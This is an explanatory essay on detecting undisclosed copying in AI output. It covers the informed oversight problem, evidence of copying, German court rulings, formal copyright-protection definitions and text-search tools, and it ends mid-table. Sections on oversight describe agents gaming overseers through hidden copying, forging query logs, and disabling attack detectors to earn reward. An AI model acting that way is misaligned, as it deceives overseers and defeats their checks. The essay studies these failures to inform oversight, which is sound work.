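# Detecting plagiarism and undisclosed copying in AI-generated work

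## The original example: an agent rewarded for new work that copies instead

Detecting plagiarism and undisclosed copying in AI-generated work means finding out whether content that an AI system presents as its own came from an earlier source. The question comes up whenever someone asks a system for something new, such as a short story, a proof, a program, or a news article. The system may produce something original, or it may copy a passage from a book in its training material or a function from a web page it recently opened, without naming the source. The person who receives the work can usually tell whether it is good, but it is harder for them to tell whether it is new, because the evidence is in another text that they may never have seen.

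Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them), drew a general problem from this situation in a 2016 blog post, *The informed oversight problem*. He was considering reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Suppose a judge rewards the system for good new stories, and can recognise a good story but not a borrowed one. A lightly altered copy of a good old story then earns as much reward as a good new one and takes much less effort, so training pushes the system towards copying, even if nobody intends this and the system has no ill will.

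### Terms

The *agent* is the AI system that produces the work. The *overseer* is the person or system that judges the work and decides whether to accept or reward it. Most agents that now write stories or code run on a *language model*, a program that predicts how a stretch of text continues, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train the model on a *training corpus*, a collection of texts, code and other material. They adjust the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts the corpus well.

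*Copying* here means that a work has certain features because the agent drew on an earlier source that has them. Copying is *undisclosed* if the agent doesn't acknowledge it in work presented as its own, and undisclosed copying is *plagiarism* if it also breaks a norm of attribution. For example, a quotation with its author's name is disclosed copying. A programmer who pastes in a standard ten-line routine without comment has copied without disclosure, but few colleagues would call it plagiarism.

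Copying depends on how a text was produced, so two identical texts don't establish it. The later author may have reached the same result without drawing on the earlier work, which is called *independent creation*. Distinguishing the two depends partly on *access*, the agent's opportunity to draw on the source. Courts have long considered resemblance and access, and have their own tests for weighing them.

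### A better-informed judge, and why that seemed enough

In Christiano's model, an agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. An overseer B looks at y and gives it a score, B(y), which A receives as its reward. The true value of producing y in response to x is U(x, y), which nobody observes directly. If x asks for an original story about a lighthouse keeper, U is high for a good, new story and low for a good story copied from an old magazine. Training A on B's scores does what B wants only to the extent that B(y) tracks U(x, y).

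Christiano at first expected this to work as long as B was more capable and better informed than A, just as an experienced editor can supervise a junior writer. If A tries a trick, a smarter B should notice it and give the work a lower score, and A then learns that tricks don't work.

This argument requires B's score to be an efficient estimate of U relative to A, a condition that jessicat (2016) stated precisely in *Informed oversight*, a wiki entry on the same problem. Roughly, this means that B's estimate may be wrong, even by a lot, but A can't predict in which direction, even using everything it knows. The output that A expects to score highest is then also the one it expects to be worth most, so pursuing the reward is the same as doing the job. According to jessicat, the condition can fail even when B is smarter than A, because A may have thoughts while producing y that B never has.

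Plagiarism is a clear example of that failure. Suppose a good original story is worth 10 and a copied one is worth 0. B reads a polished story, can't tell where it came from, and believes from experience that nine in ten such stories are original. B's best estimate of its value is therefore 9, which is reasonable given what B knows. But if A copied the story, A knows that its true value is 0 and that B's reward will be 9 too high. A would also get 9 for writing a story from scratch, which takes much more work, so the reward gives A some reason to copy instead.

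General ability does little to help B detect the copying. B may know more about literature than A and have better taste, but not know, for example, that the third chapter comes from a certain forgotten novel. A knows this because A used the novel, while B would have to search for the source. Summarizing Christiano's later return to the problem in the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah wrote that an agent asked for novel literature may plagiarize from one book, and the overseer may be unable to search through all the books.

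### The oracle toy model

Christiano also gave a simplified mathematical version of the problem, which shows how wide the gap between A and B can get. It uses an oracle, O, a function that takes a string of bits and returns another. Anyone can query O but nobody can look inside it, so the number of queries a task requires measures how hard it is.

The task x is a short string. A valid answer is a string y, ten times as long as x, such that O(y) begins with x. B can check an answer by querying O once on y and comparing the first few bits of the output with x. The honest way to find an answer is to try strings until one passes.

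O also has a back door. For any string z, let y = O(zxx), where zxx is z followed by two copies of x. Then O(y) begins with x, so y passes the same check. We assume that O otherwise behaves like a random function. In the analogy with plagiarism, z is the earlier book and y is the piece derived from it. The check stands for B's judgement of quality, and B wants to reward only the answers that A found by honest search.

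Suppose x is 10 bits long. Then y has 100 bits, and z must have 80 for zxx to be as long as y. A randomly chosen y has a 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of passing.

| What someone wants to do | Queries to O |
|---|---|
| Check that an answer passes | 1 |
| Find an answer honestly | about 1,000 |
| Make an answer through the back door | 1 |
| Find z, given only x and y | up to 2^80, about 1.2 × 10^24 |
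| Spot the back door in a list of A's queries | 0 or 1 |

Trying every z at a billion queries a second would take about 38 million years. Making B stronger than A by any ordinary margin doesn't help much either. With a million times the honest agent's budget, B could try about 2^30 of the 2^80 candidates, which gives it less than one chance in 10^15 of finding the right one.

With a complete list of A's queries, B can tell whether A cheated. B looks for an entry that ends in xx and whose result was y. If there is one, A cheated. If A did the work honestly, the list shows about a thousand failed attempts and then a success.

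The list would be better evidence than the search even if the search took no computation. There are about 2^80 back-door answers to a given x, and about 2^90 strings of 100 bits that pass the check, so roughly one honest answer in a thousand will have the form O(zxx) by coincidence, which is a small-scale case of independent creation. Even if B had unlimited computing power and found z, there would still be a small chance that A had never used it. B would need the history of how A got to y to rule that out.

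How reliable does detection have to be to change A's behaviour? Let the reward be worth R queries of effort, and let B catch a back-door answer with probability p and then pay nothing. Honest search nets R − 1,024 on average, and cheating nets (1 − p)R − 1. Honesty pays better when p is greater than 1,023/R. If the reward is worth 10,000 queries, B needs to catch a little more than one cheat in ten. If it is worth 1,100, B needs to catch 93 in a hundred. So a mediocre detector can be enough where honest work is cheap relative to the reward, and a very good one may fail where originality costs almost as much as it earns. (With a penalty on top of the lost reward, B can make do with a lower p.)

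Copying is harder to detect in the toy model than in most real plagiarism. O scrambles its input completely, so y bears no visible trace of z, whereas a copied paragraph usually keeps some of its wording, and someone with the right collection of texts can find the original quickly. The model better fits the worst case, where someone takes an idea and changes every surface feature. But the model also makes detection too easy in one way, because it assumes that the list of queries is complete and that A can't edit it. A cheating agent that wrote its own list could leave out the one query that matters and add a thousand plausible failures.

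### Claims that an agent can prove and claims that it can't

One option is to reward A only after it shows that its work is original. Whether this can work depends on the kind of claim A would have to prove, and the examples in jessicat's entry help show how these kinds of claims differ.

In one of them, A outputs part of a Sudoku solution, and the output has value only if it fits some solution of the whole puzzle. B can solve the puzzle too, but its solutions may not agree with A's fragment, so B can't tell whether the fragment has value. In another, A produces pictures of cats, which have value only if they contain no steganographic message (one hidden in the image data where a viewer won't notice it). B can't tell which pictures are clean, so it has to score them all alike, either withholding the reward from clean pictures or also rewarding those with hidden messages.

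jessicat restates both situations with a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to run backwards (SHA-256, a standard function for fingerprinting files, is the example given). Call it O again. If B wants strings of the form O(111x), B can't recognise one by looking at it. If B wants strings that are *not* of the form O(111x) for any short x, B can't recognise those either.

A comment on Arbital's copy of *Informed oversight* makes the key distinction between tasks where a good answer has a short proof and tasks where only a bad answer does. With the Sudoku fragment and the string that should have the form O(111x), A can justify its answer by showing B the full solution or the x, which B can check quickly. With the cat pictures and the string that should lack the form, there is no short proof that an answer is good, only a short proof that it is bad, which consists of the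 hidden message or the x. The comment ends with the question of how to elicit these negative arguments.

As in the cat picture example, there is no short proof of originality. Proving it would require showing that the agent didn't take the piece from any source anywhere, which no single document can show. Plagiarism can often be proved by putting the source next to the work, so that anyone can compare them. But the agent is best placed to produce that proof, and under the reward scheme it would lose reward by producing it. Christiano tries to get around this problem by making the agent show its work.

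jessicat discusses two ways out. B could observe A's thought process along with the output y, and so have all of A's information. But B then has to understand how A is built, and jessicat would have preferred a solution that assumes very little about this. For the string that should lack the form O(111x), B could instead reward A for generating its string in a provably random way, which makes the forbidden form very unlikely. jessicat doubted that this carries over to problems much different from that one, and the doubt seems right for stories and proofs, since nobody wants those generated at random. It does have one feature worth keeping, which is that it controls how A makes the string instead of inspecting the string afterwards.

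Christiano later proposed using a stronger overseer, one that is universal. The Alignment Newsletter informally calls an overseer universal if we would trust its beliefs over those of any program in some class, whatever those programs report. A universal overseer knows whatever the agent knows, so if the agent knows that it took the story from a certain book, the overseer knows it too and lowers the reward. The supporting argument assumes that the overseer rewards each action with its expected true value according to the overseer's own beliefs, and that the agent always chooses the action with the higher reward. If the agent chooses one story over another, the overseer believes the chosen story is worth more. We trust the overseer's beliefs over the agent's and our own, so we should believe this too.

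Shah found this the most convincing use of universality he reviewed, because the whole difficulty was that the overseer didn't know what the agent knows. That is fair, but the argument assumes a sufficient overseer without explaining how to build one, which is the hard part. In the practical version Shah describes, the overseer can look at the agent's computation as a hint. He leaves open whether techniques for reading a neural network's internal workings are strong enough to make the hint useful.

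### Whether original art matters enough

A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Reward Engineering*, a later post by Christiano, said the problem had never seemed well motivated because it wasn't clear why it mattered whether an AI can make original art. The reader asked for an example with higher stakes.

In reply, Christiano pointed to an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. Its overseer may see every bit that crosses the network and still learn almost nothing, since a harmless-looking sequence of bits can do great damage. If the overseer rewards the agent whenever no attack seems to have happened, training favours any action that leads the overseer to conclude that all is well, including disabling the mechanisms that would have revealed an attack. As with the borrowed story, the agent has information about its own output that would change the score, and the overseer doesn't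 have it.

The reader then suggested giving a low score to anything the overseer doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an overseer who refuses them all loses much of the agent's value. He added that actions don't divide neatly into those we understand and those we don't, because almost any action has some consequences we understand and some we don't. This approach also fails for plagiarism, because an editor who rejects every story whose originality is in doubt will reject all good stories, including the honest ones.

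Another suggestion in the same exchange was to let the overseer look at the agent's training data. Christiano granted that this is a reason to think the problem isn't hopeless, but he didn't think it solved the problem, because nothing guarantees that the overseer can use the data as well as the agent did. For example, an overseer with the whole training corpus can search for a copied sentence more easily than for a copied plot or the key step of a proof.

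By the end, the reader understood the problem better but still found it less well defined than others in the field, partly because it lacked a clear motivating example. The complaint is partly fair if the art example is meant to illustrate danger. But plagiarism has an advantage over network defence as a test case, because an experimenter can give an agent a known text, ask for original work, and see whether the overseer notices any copying.

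### How a source gets into the work

In the toy model, A can reach z only by querying O. A present-day agent can draw on a source in three ways, and each leaves different evidence.

The source may have been in the training corpus, leaving enough in the model's weights for it to reproduce the source's wording or ideas. The agent does not open the source during the task, so even a perfect log of the task contains no trace of it. In the toy model's terms, the query that would reveal the copying took place months earlier, before anyone had set the task.

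The prompt is the text that the model receives at the start of a task. It includes the user's request, any attached documents, and often standing instructions from the developer that the user never sees. An overseer who has the full prompt can compare the work with it directly, but one who has only the user's part may miss the source.

*Material opened during the task.* Many agents can search the web, read files and run programs, so an agent may copy from a page or file it opened while working on its answer. Opening that page or file is the closest match to a query to O, and a list of what the agent opened serves the same purpose as the list of queries in the model.

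Christiano's example assumes that A knows which texts it drew on, which is less certain when the copied text comes from training. A person copying from an open book knows the source, but a language model can produce a memorized passage token by token without ever identifying the book. It may have no more information about the origin of that passage than about the origin of any other sentence it writes, so an overseer who knew everything the agent knew might still learn nothing about the source. The Alignment Newsletter reports a similar objection to universality in general, that training may condense search into weights that work like a lookup table, to which nobody would ascribe beliefs. Shah accepted the point and concluded that the overseer must be universal with respect to the entire training process as well as the finished agent. To detect copying, such an overseer would have to connect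 a passage in the output with a text in the training data.

The routes also overlap, because a well-known article may be in the training corpus and the agent may open it again during the task. A log entry showing that the agent opened the article proves that the agent had access to it, but not that the agent used it. If the log has no such entry, the agent did not open the article during the task, but it may still have seen it in training.

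## When resemblance proves copying and when it does not

An overseer who has no log of the task can only compare the finished piece with earlier text that resembles it. The comparison shows how similar the two are, but an accusation of copying is a claim about why they are similar. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes an example from the US Supreme Court's 1991 opinion in Feist v. Rural, in which two poets, each unaware of the other, compose identical poems. Neither poem is new, but both are original in the legal sense because neither poet copied.

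Resemblance is still evidence of copying. How strong it is depends on how likely the resemblance would be under each explanation, which Bayes' rule expresses as odds:

odds of copying after the comparison = odds before it × P(resemblance given copying) / P(resemblance given independent creation)

The odds before the comparison come from everything else the overseer knows, such as whether the agent had access to the source and how often it copies on similar tasks. The overseer multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the resemblance if the agent copied divided by its probability if the agent did not. Suppose one story in ten is copied, so the odds start at 1 to 9. A resemblance that is 90 times as likely under copying moves them to 10 to 1, or about 91%. Even a striking resemblance leaves them at 1 to 9 if it is equally likely either way.

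### Arbitrary details and forced ones

A shared mistake is strong evidence of copying, because two works are far more likely to share one if one copied the other than if they were written independently. Suppose a bibliography says that an essay starts on page 317 when it starts on page 371, and a later bibliography has the same error. Someone who copied the entry would probably reproduce the error without noticing. Someone who looked up the essay would probably get the number right, and if they got it wrong, they could have made many other mistakes instead. If both bibliographies say 371, the match is only weak evidence of copying, because both authors could have taken the number from the essay itself.

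Publishers of maps and reference books have created such errors on purpose, by adding a street that doesn't exist or a word that nobody uses. Feist v. Rural involved entries of this kind. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, had put fictitious listings in its directory to detect copying, and four of them turned up in a directory published by Feist. Nobody collecting real names and numbers would have come up with those four. Rural still lost, because the Court held that an alphabetical list of names and numbers wasn't original enough for copyright to protect. (Researchers plant marks in training text on the same principle, to test whether a developer used it.)

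A trap entry shows where the information originated, but a publisher may have copied it indirectly. If a third directory had already copied Rural's listings, a publisher could have taken the fictitious names from that directory without ever opening Rural's. Two works can also resemble each other because both drew on a third. In these cases, coincidence and copying from the source the overseer suspects are both poor explanations for the resemblance.

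At the other extreme, the task more or less forces some features. Nearly every programmer who adds up a list of numbers in a given language writes the same loop. If 95% of independent programmers would write it and 99% of copyists would reproduce it, the likelihood ratio is about 1.04, so the match is almost no evidence of copying. Similarly, if a theorem has only one short proof, anyone who writes a short proof will write that one. A sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order) that uses very few comparisons may match a published one for the same reason. So one misspelled variable name can be better evidence than twenty identical lines that a library's interface requires. The overseer needs enough knowledge of the field to tell which choices the task left open.

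### How long a match can be by chance

For ordinary prose, an overseer can roughly estimate how long an identical run of words has to be before coincidence becomes a poor explanation. Let N be the number of tokens in the corpus, L the number in the agent's output, and k the number in the matching run. Let 2^(−h) be the chance that two independent writers whose texts have matched so far choose the same next token. If h is 3 bits, that chance is one in eight.

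A given run of k tokens in the output then matches a given run in the corpus with probability 2^(−hk). There are about L places where a run can start in the output and about N in the corpus, so there are about N × L pairs to compare. The expected number of accidental matches is therefore about

N × L × 2^(−hk)

For a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, an output of 500 tokens, and an assumed h of 3 bits per token, N × L is 3 × 10^15, or about 2^51.4. The expected number of chance matches of k tokens therefore falls below one when 3k passes 51.4, at about 17 tokens, or roughly a dozen English words.

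| Length of the matching run | Expected accidental matches |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | about 2.8 million |
| 17 tokens | 1.3 |
| 20 tokens | 0.003 |
| 30 tokens | about 2 × 10^−12 |

A corpus ten times as large raises the threshold by only about one token. The assumed value of h matters much more. The threshold is 26 tokens if h is 2 bits and 51 tokens if h is 1 bit.

The threshold also depends on whether the overseer searched the whole corpus or already suspected one source. Comparing the output with a single 500-token story involves only 250,000 pairs, which lowers the threshold to 6 tokens. A ten-token match with that story would occur by chance in about one in 4,300 such comparisons, whereas a search of the whole corpus should turn up millions of accidental ten-token matches.

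To use the estimate in the odds formula, suppose that half of all copied pieces keep a run of at least 20 tokens from their source. The likelihood ratio for such a run is then about 0.5/0.0026, or 190, and odds of 1 to 9 become about 21 to 1.

Real text departs from this model because tokens aren't equally hard to predict. The first half of a proverb makes the second half nearly certain, so the extra tokens add almost no evidence of copying. Famous quotations appear in thousands of unrelated works. A standard software licence is hundreds of tokens long and appears word for word in an enormous number of files, so two programs that share it may have nothing else in common. Two reporters working from the same press release will also share names, figures and phrases. All of these produce innocent matches longer than 17 tokens, so the threshold is better for dismissing short matches than for proving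 copying from long ones. A piece with no long matches may still be copied, since a careful paraphrase can avoid them.

A better estimate would be based on how likely a writer or model that never had access to the source would be to produce the specific words that matched.

### Access and similarity in court

US copyright law divides the question in a similar way. According to the model jury instructions that Vyas and colleagues cite, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) describes access as a reasonable opportunity to view the original, such as when it is online. The tests for similarity are vague and vary between jurisdictions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asks whether an ordinary audience would find the works substantially similar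 in "total concept and feel". A defendant who created the work independently has not infringed, however close the resemblance.

In the odds formula, access affects the odds before the comparison, and similarity affects the likelihood ratio. If there was no access, the starting odds are zero and no resemblance can raise them. Access is a useful test for a novelist, who has read some books and not others. It is less useful for a model trained on much of the public web, because the model has had access to almost anything a plaintiff might have published there. The case that such a model copied therefore depends almost entirely on similarity.

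A court may find that an agent copied a work without infringing its copyright. Copyright protects how a work expresses ideas, not the ideas themselves, so it may cover the text and photographs in a cookbook but not the method of cooking a dish. Fair use also permits some copying of protected expression. An agent that takes an essay's whole argument and rewrites every sentence may therefore avoid infringement even though it copied without disclosure.

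### How a Munich court ruled out coincidence

GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. In November 2025, the Munich regional court found that OpenAI's models 4 and 4o had memorized the lyrics, and that this counted as reproduction under German copyright law (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

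Both sides accepted that the lyrics were in the training data, so access was not in dispute. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were or how the chorus went, and it had returned altered but clearly recognisable versions. The chatbot didn't search online, so the words couldn't have come from a page it opened while answering.

OpenAI replied that a user can provoke such an output. As an example, it had given the chatbot a riddle with thirteen small tasks, each with a one-word answer, and told it to join the answers into a sentence. The result contained lines from two of the songs. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) thought the riddle supported GEMA's case, since it showed how much steering it takes to get lyrics that way. It is useful to compare how much of the output each prompt supplies. The riddle's clues give away nearly every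 word, whereas a question that contains only the song's title leaves the rest of the lyric to come from somewhere else.

The court then rejected chance as an explanation in two sentences, without a calculation, because the lyrics were too long and complex. The estimate above supports that conclusion. If a lyric and an output have 300 tokens each, the expected number of accidental matches of 30 consecutive tokens is below 10^−22. Choruses are more predictable than the estimate assumes, but not by enough to change the conclusion. The case was easy, though, because GEMA knew which songs to compare and that the model had trained on them. An overseer who has asked for new lyrics may know neither.

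OpenAI has appealed, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies of their training data that anyone can call up. This argument bears on whether a model contains a copy in the legal sense. It wouldn't make the resemblance accidental, because statistical relationships that reliably yield one particular lyric must have come from that lyric.

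In July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, a company whose model generates music, in a case where copying was harder to infer. According to DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, GEMA had entered the original lyrics, title and musical style of six songs, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno argued that the prompts had narrowed the range of possible outputs and that learned statistical patterns explained any remaining similarity. The court again ruled out coincidence because the songs were long and complex, according to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that Suno plans to appeal.

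Suno's argument has some merit, because lyrics fix the number of syllables and suggest where the stresses fall, which makes some melodies more likely than others. One way to test it is to give the same lyrics to a similar generator that never trained on the songs. If that generator rarely produced the tunes, the prompt couldn't explain the resemblance.

### Comparing a model with one that never had access

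Vyas and colleagues build a similar comparison into a mathematical definition, *near access-freeness*. For a copyrighted work C, let safe be a model trained without access to C. Given a prompt x, the actual model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work C and every output y,

p(y given x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y given x)

Adding this up over all the outputs that resemble C gives

p(similar to C) ≤ 2^k × safe(similar to C)

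Suppose the safe model produces a 50-token passage with probability 2^−150 (3 bits per token). If k is 20, the actual model produces it with probability at most 2^−130, even if the passage was in its corpus.

The definition also limits how strongly an output can indicate that the model trained on C. The ratio of p to safe is the likelihood ratio for that hypothesis, so a single output can multiply its odds by at most 2^k. With k = 1, the odds can at most double.

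To build such a model, the developers divide the corpus in two and train one model on each half. If C is in only one half, one of the two models was not trained on it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to one. A passage that only one model has memorized usually still has a low probability after rescaling, because the other model gives it a low probability.

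The guarantee covers only what the model learned in training. If a user includes C in the prompt and asks the model to print it, the safe model prints C, so the actual model may do the same. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable, and compare it to pasting a copyrighted text into a word processor. A near access-free agent can therefore still copy from its prompt or from a page it opened.

Cohen proved that near access-free models can also reproduce their training data word for word. In his first construction, two models are each trained on half of the corpus, and the training procedure adds a lookup table to each. When a prompt lists the ideas of a work in a model's half, that model returns the work itself. Suppose the ideas belong to only one work, which is in the first half. The first model returns it with probability 1 and gives every other text 0, while the second model gives the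 work, say, 2^−150. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each text, then rescales them to sum to 1. Only the copied work has a nonzero probability before rescaling, so the combined model returns it with probability 1. This still meets the definition because k depends on the prompt, and here it is 150. The upper bound on the probability of copying is then 2^150 × 2^−150, or 1, which doesn't limit copying.

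Requiring a small k on every prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a user can send many prompts. If k is 1 and the safe model answers every prompt with a coin flip, the actual model is allowed to answer with a bit of the training data every time, because a guaranteed answer is only twice as likely as the same answer from a coin flip. A user who collects 150 such answers has 150 bits of the training data. Cohen shows that a user can recover all the training data this way for any k above zero, though a smaller k requires more queries.

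Cohen calls a training procedure *tainted* if it lets a user who knows only a work's unprotected ideas get copied text out of the model. The proofs use models that work as lookup tables, which nobody builds as chatbots, so they don't show that ordinary models made with the method would copy. Cohen accepts that the method may give useful protection in many natural settings, but argues that the definition alone doesn't guarantee it.

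Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann raise a legal objection, which Cohen also reports. Someone who copies a plaintiff's work is still liable even if they would otherwise have taken the same text from another source. If a second copy of C stays in the corpus, the supposedly safe model may learn C from that copy, and the comparison will then miss the copying.

### Clean-room protection

Cohen's alternative borrows from reverse engineering. In a clean room, a team receives the specification of a product but not the product itself, and builds a compatible version. Any resemblance is then independent creation, provided that nobody on the team already knew the original. (That condition is hard to meet for an agent whose training corpus may have included it, which is one difficulty in the dispute over an AI-assisted rewrite of chardet, a code library.)

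The definition applies to a person using a model, who may send any number of prompts and edit the results. For each copyrighted work c, the clean room is a hypothetical in which the developers removed c and everything derived from it from the corpus before training. A user is *β-blameless* if, in the clean room for every c, they have at most a β chance of producing something substantially similar to c or to a copyrighted work that the corpus never gave access to. A training procedure is *(κ, β)-clean* if, in the real world, every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of producing something substantially similar to any copyrighted work. So κ limits the risk of copying with the actual model, and β limits the risk that the user would have created even if the model had not had access to the work.

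Cohen shows that *differential privacy* can provide this protection. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one item in the corpus changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A looser version also allows a small additive error, δ. Developers usually achieve this by adding carefully chosen noise during training. Cohen's result also requires a *golden* corpus, in which no two items derive from the same copyrighted work.

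Removing c and everything derived from it then means removing at most one item. A user's chance of producing something similar to c is therefore at most e^ε times as high in the real world as in the clean room, or e^ε × β. Adding this up over the N copyrighted works to which the corpus gives access, and adding β for all the others, gives a total risk of

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β

when δ is zero. The factor e^ε covers everything the user can get out of the trained model, so sending more prompts doesn't weaken it as it weakens near access-freeness.

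This places a very strict demand on the user. Cohen takes ε = 5 and N = 200,000 and compares someone writing a wedding toast, who might accept a 10% risk of copying, with Stephen King, who might accept one in a billion. By the formula, the toast requires a β of about 3 × 10^−9 and the novel about 3 × 10^−17. (Cohen gives roughly 10^−6 and 10^−15, which is about what the formula yields without the factor e^ε.) He conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about 10^−6 or 10^−9. Only the lower of these would be enough for the toast, and neither is close to enough for the novel. With the same ε, 20,000 works and a β of 10^−9, the total risk is about 0.3%, which many users would accept.

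Cohen considers it hopeless to build a golden corpus large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch. He thinks a corpus of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and could be enough for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller collection. The guarantee would then cover the fine-tuning data but not what the model had learned before. Blamelessness is harder still, because nobody, including the user, can check it. Cohen admits that he has no good argument that people can avoid being unduly influenced by what they have read, only a strong belief that he could do it himself.

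He therefore proposes a simpler rule, under which the provider pays for copying if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides can settle whether it does by examining the corpus, without reconstructing what the user knew or intended.

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran object to this approach, arguing that copyright can't be reduced to privacy. According to Cohen, they consider such guarantees too strict because they also limit the influence of material anyone may use, such as public-domain works, ideas, and passages that qualify as fair use. They also consider the guarantees too lenient, because a protected passage may appear in many copies, adaptations and excerpts. Removing one changes little, so a model can satisfy the guarantee and still reproduce the passage.

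Cohen agrees with both criticisms but says that nobody was proposing to replace copyright law with a formula. He wants conditions that are enough to prevent infringement, even if they also rule out some lawful uses. He accepts conditions that are too strict, which later work may loosen, but not ones that are too lenient to prevent infringement, so he requires a golden corpus. That is a good answer for a developer deciding how to train a model. It helps less with a dispute about a finished work, because most models carry no such guarantee, and the lack of one doesn't show that a particular passage was copied. Like copyright, the definitions also don't protect ideas, so an agent could satisfy all of them while restating an author's central idea in new words without naming the author.

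## Searching for matching text and code

An overseer who has asked for a new story usually has no particular source in mind, unlike GEMA in the Munich lyrics case, and has to find a candidate before comparing anything. Researchers call this search for a suspect work's unknown originals in a large collection *source retrieval*. A training corpus can hold trillions of tokens, too many to reread for every output, so search tools sort or summarize the corpus once, in advance, and use the result for each lookup. The tools differ mainly in how much an agent can change a copied passage before the search misses it.

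### Exact matches

The fastest way to find identical wording uses a *suffix array*. A suffix of a text is the part that runs from some position to the end. A suffix array puts all the suffixes in alphabetical order and stores only the position where each one starts. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the string aabaca, whose positions run from 0 to 5.

| Row | Suffix | Starting position |
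|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 5 |
| 2 | aabaca | 0 |
| 3 | abaca | 1 |
| 4 | aca | 3 |
| 5 | baca | 2 |
| 6 | ca | 4 |

Suffixes that begin the same way are next to each other. To count how often the letter a occurs, the search needs only the first and last rows whose suffix begins with a. These are rows 1 and 4, so the count is four. The search finds each row by checking the middle entry of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the row, and repeating. Finding a row among a trillion entries takes about 40 steps.

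Infini-gram does the same with tokens instead of letters. Its index needs two bytes for each token and five for each position. Liu and colleagues built the index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine, using 10 terabytes of disk. Counting a phrase's occurrences then took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase was.

An overseer doesn't know in advance which part of an output to look up. OLMoTrace, a tool for tracing the answers of the OLMo language models, therefore finds the longest match that starts at each token. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) shows that this takes only one search per token. Suppose the output contains abc and the corpus is aabaca. The string abc doesn't occur in the corpus, but it would belong between abaca and aca in the sorted table of the corpus's suffixes. The suffix that shares the longest beginning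 with abc must be one of these two neighbours. The first shares ab and the second shares only a, so the longest match is ab.

OLMoTrace then processes an answer in five steps:

1. It finds the longest match at every token and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the rarest matches, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. To measure rarity, it multiplies together the frequencies of the individual tokens in the corpus, which favours long matches with unusual words.
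3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges matches that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the user's prompt and the answer, giving rare words more weight.

The largest OLMo model that the tool supported had a corpus of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds per answer.

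The rarity measure treats tokens as independent, so it overestimates the rarity of predictable text such as proverbs. Still, when Liu and colleagues ranked matches by rarity instead of length, the average relevance of the top five documents rose slightly, from 1.37 to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 3. But these scores measure whether a document is about the same subject as the answer, not how often the search finds the source of a copied passage.

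*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) introduces SimpleTrace, an open-source rebuild of OLMoTrace's method that can check thousands of outputs at a time. The two tools merge matches differently. Suppose one document contains "the old keeper climbed the stairs", another contains "climbed the stairs in the dark", and the output reads "the old keeper climbed the stairs in the dark". OLMoTrace highlights all nine words as a single match, even if no document contains them together. SimpleTrace merges two matches only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus, so it doesn't overstate the length of a match.

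SimpleTrace can also follow a match across sentences, so a copied paragraph shows up as one long match instead of several short ones. Barmina and colleagues tested it with 360 passages from three corpora, and it retrieved the source document for 357. The other three passages each occurred in more than ten documents, and the tool returned ten that contained the text.

These tools find only identical wording. If an agent copies a paragraph and changes one word in every ten, the longest match may be nine words, which is short enough to occur by chance.

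### Fingerprints

*Fingerprinting* tolerates more editing because it compares many small pieces of two texts instead of looking for one long match. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes the version used by MOSS, a service that instructors use to check programming assignments for plagiarism.

Winnowing first removes spaces and punctuation and makes every letter lowercase, so "The lamp went out" becomes thelampwentout. It then cuts this into overlapping pieces of k characters. With k = 5, there are ten pieces: thela, helam, elamp, and so on. A hash function turns each piece into a number, and always gives identical pieces the same number. Suppose the ten hashes are 61, 23, 87, 45, 12, 70, 38, 94, 29 and 56.

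Storing every hash would make the index larger than the texts. Winnowing instead slides a window of w hashes along the list and keeps the smallest hash in each window (the rightmost one if there is a tie). With w = 4, a list of ten hashes has seven windows.

| Window | Smallest hash | Piece |
|---|---|---|
| 61, 23, 87, 45 | 23 | helam |
| 23, 87, 45, 12 | 12 | ampwe |
| 87, 45, 12, 70 | 12 | ampwe |
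| 45, 12, 70, 38 | 12 | ampwe |
| 12, 70, 38, 94 | 12 | ampwe |
| 70, 38, 94, 29 | 29 | entou |
| 38, 94, 29, 56 | 29 | entou |

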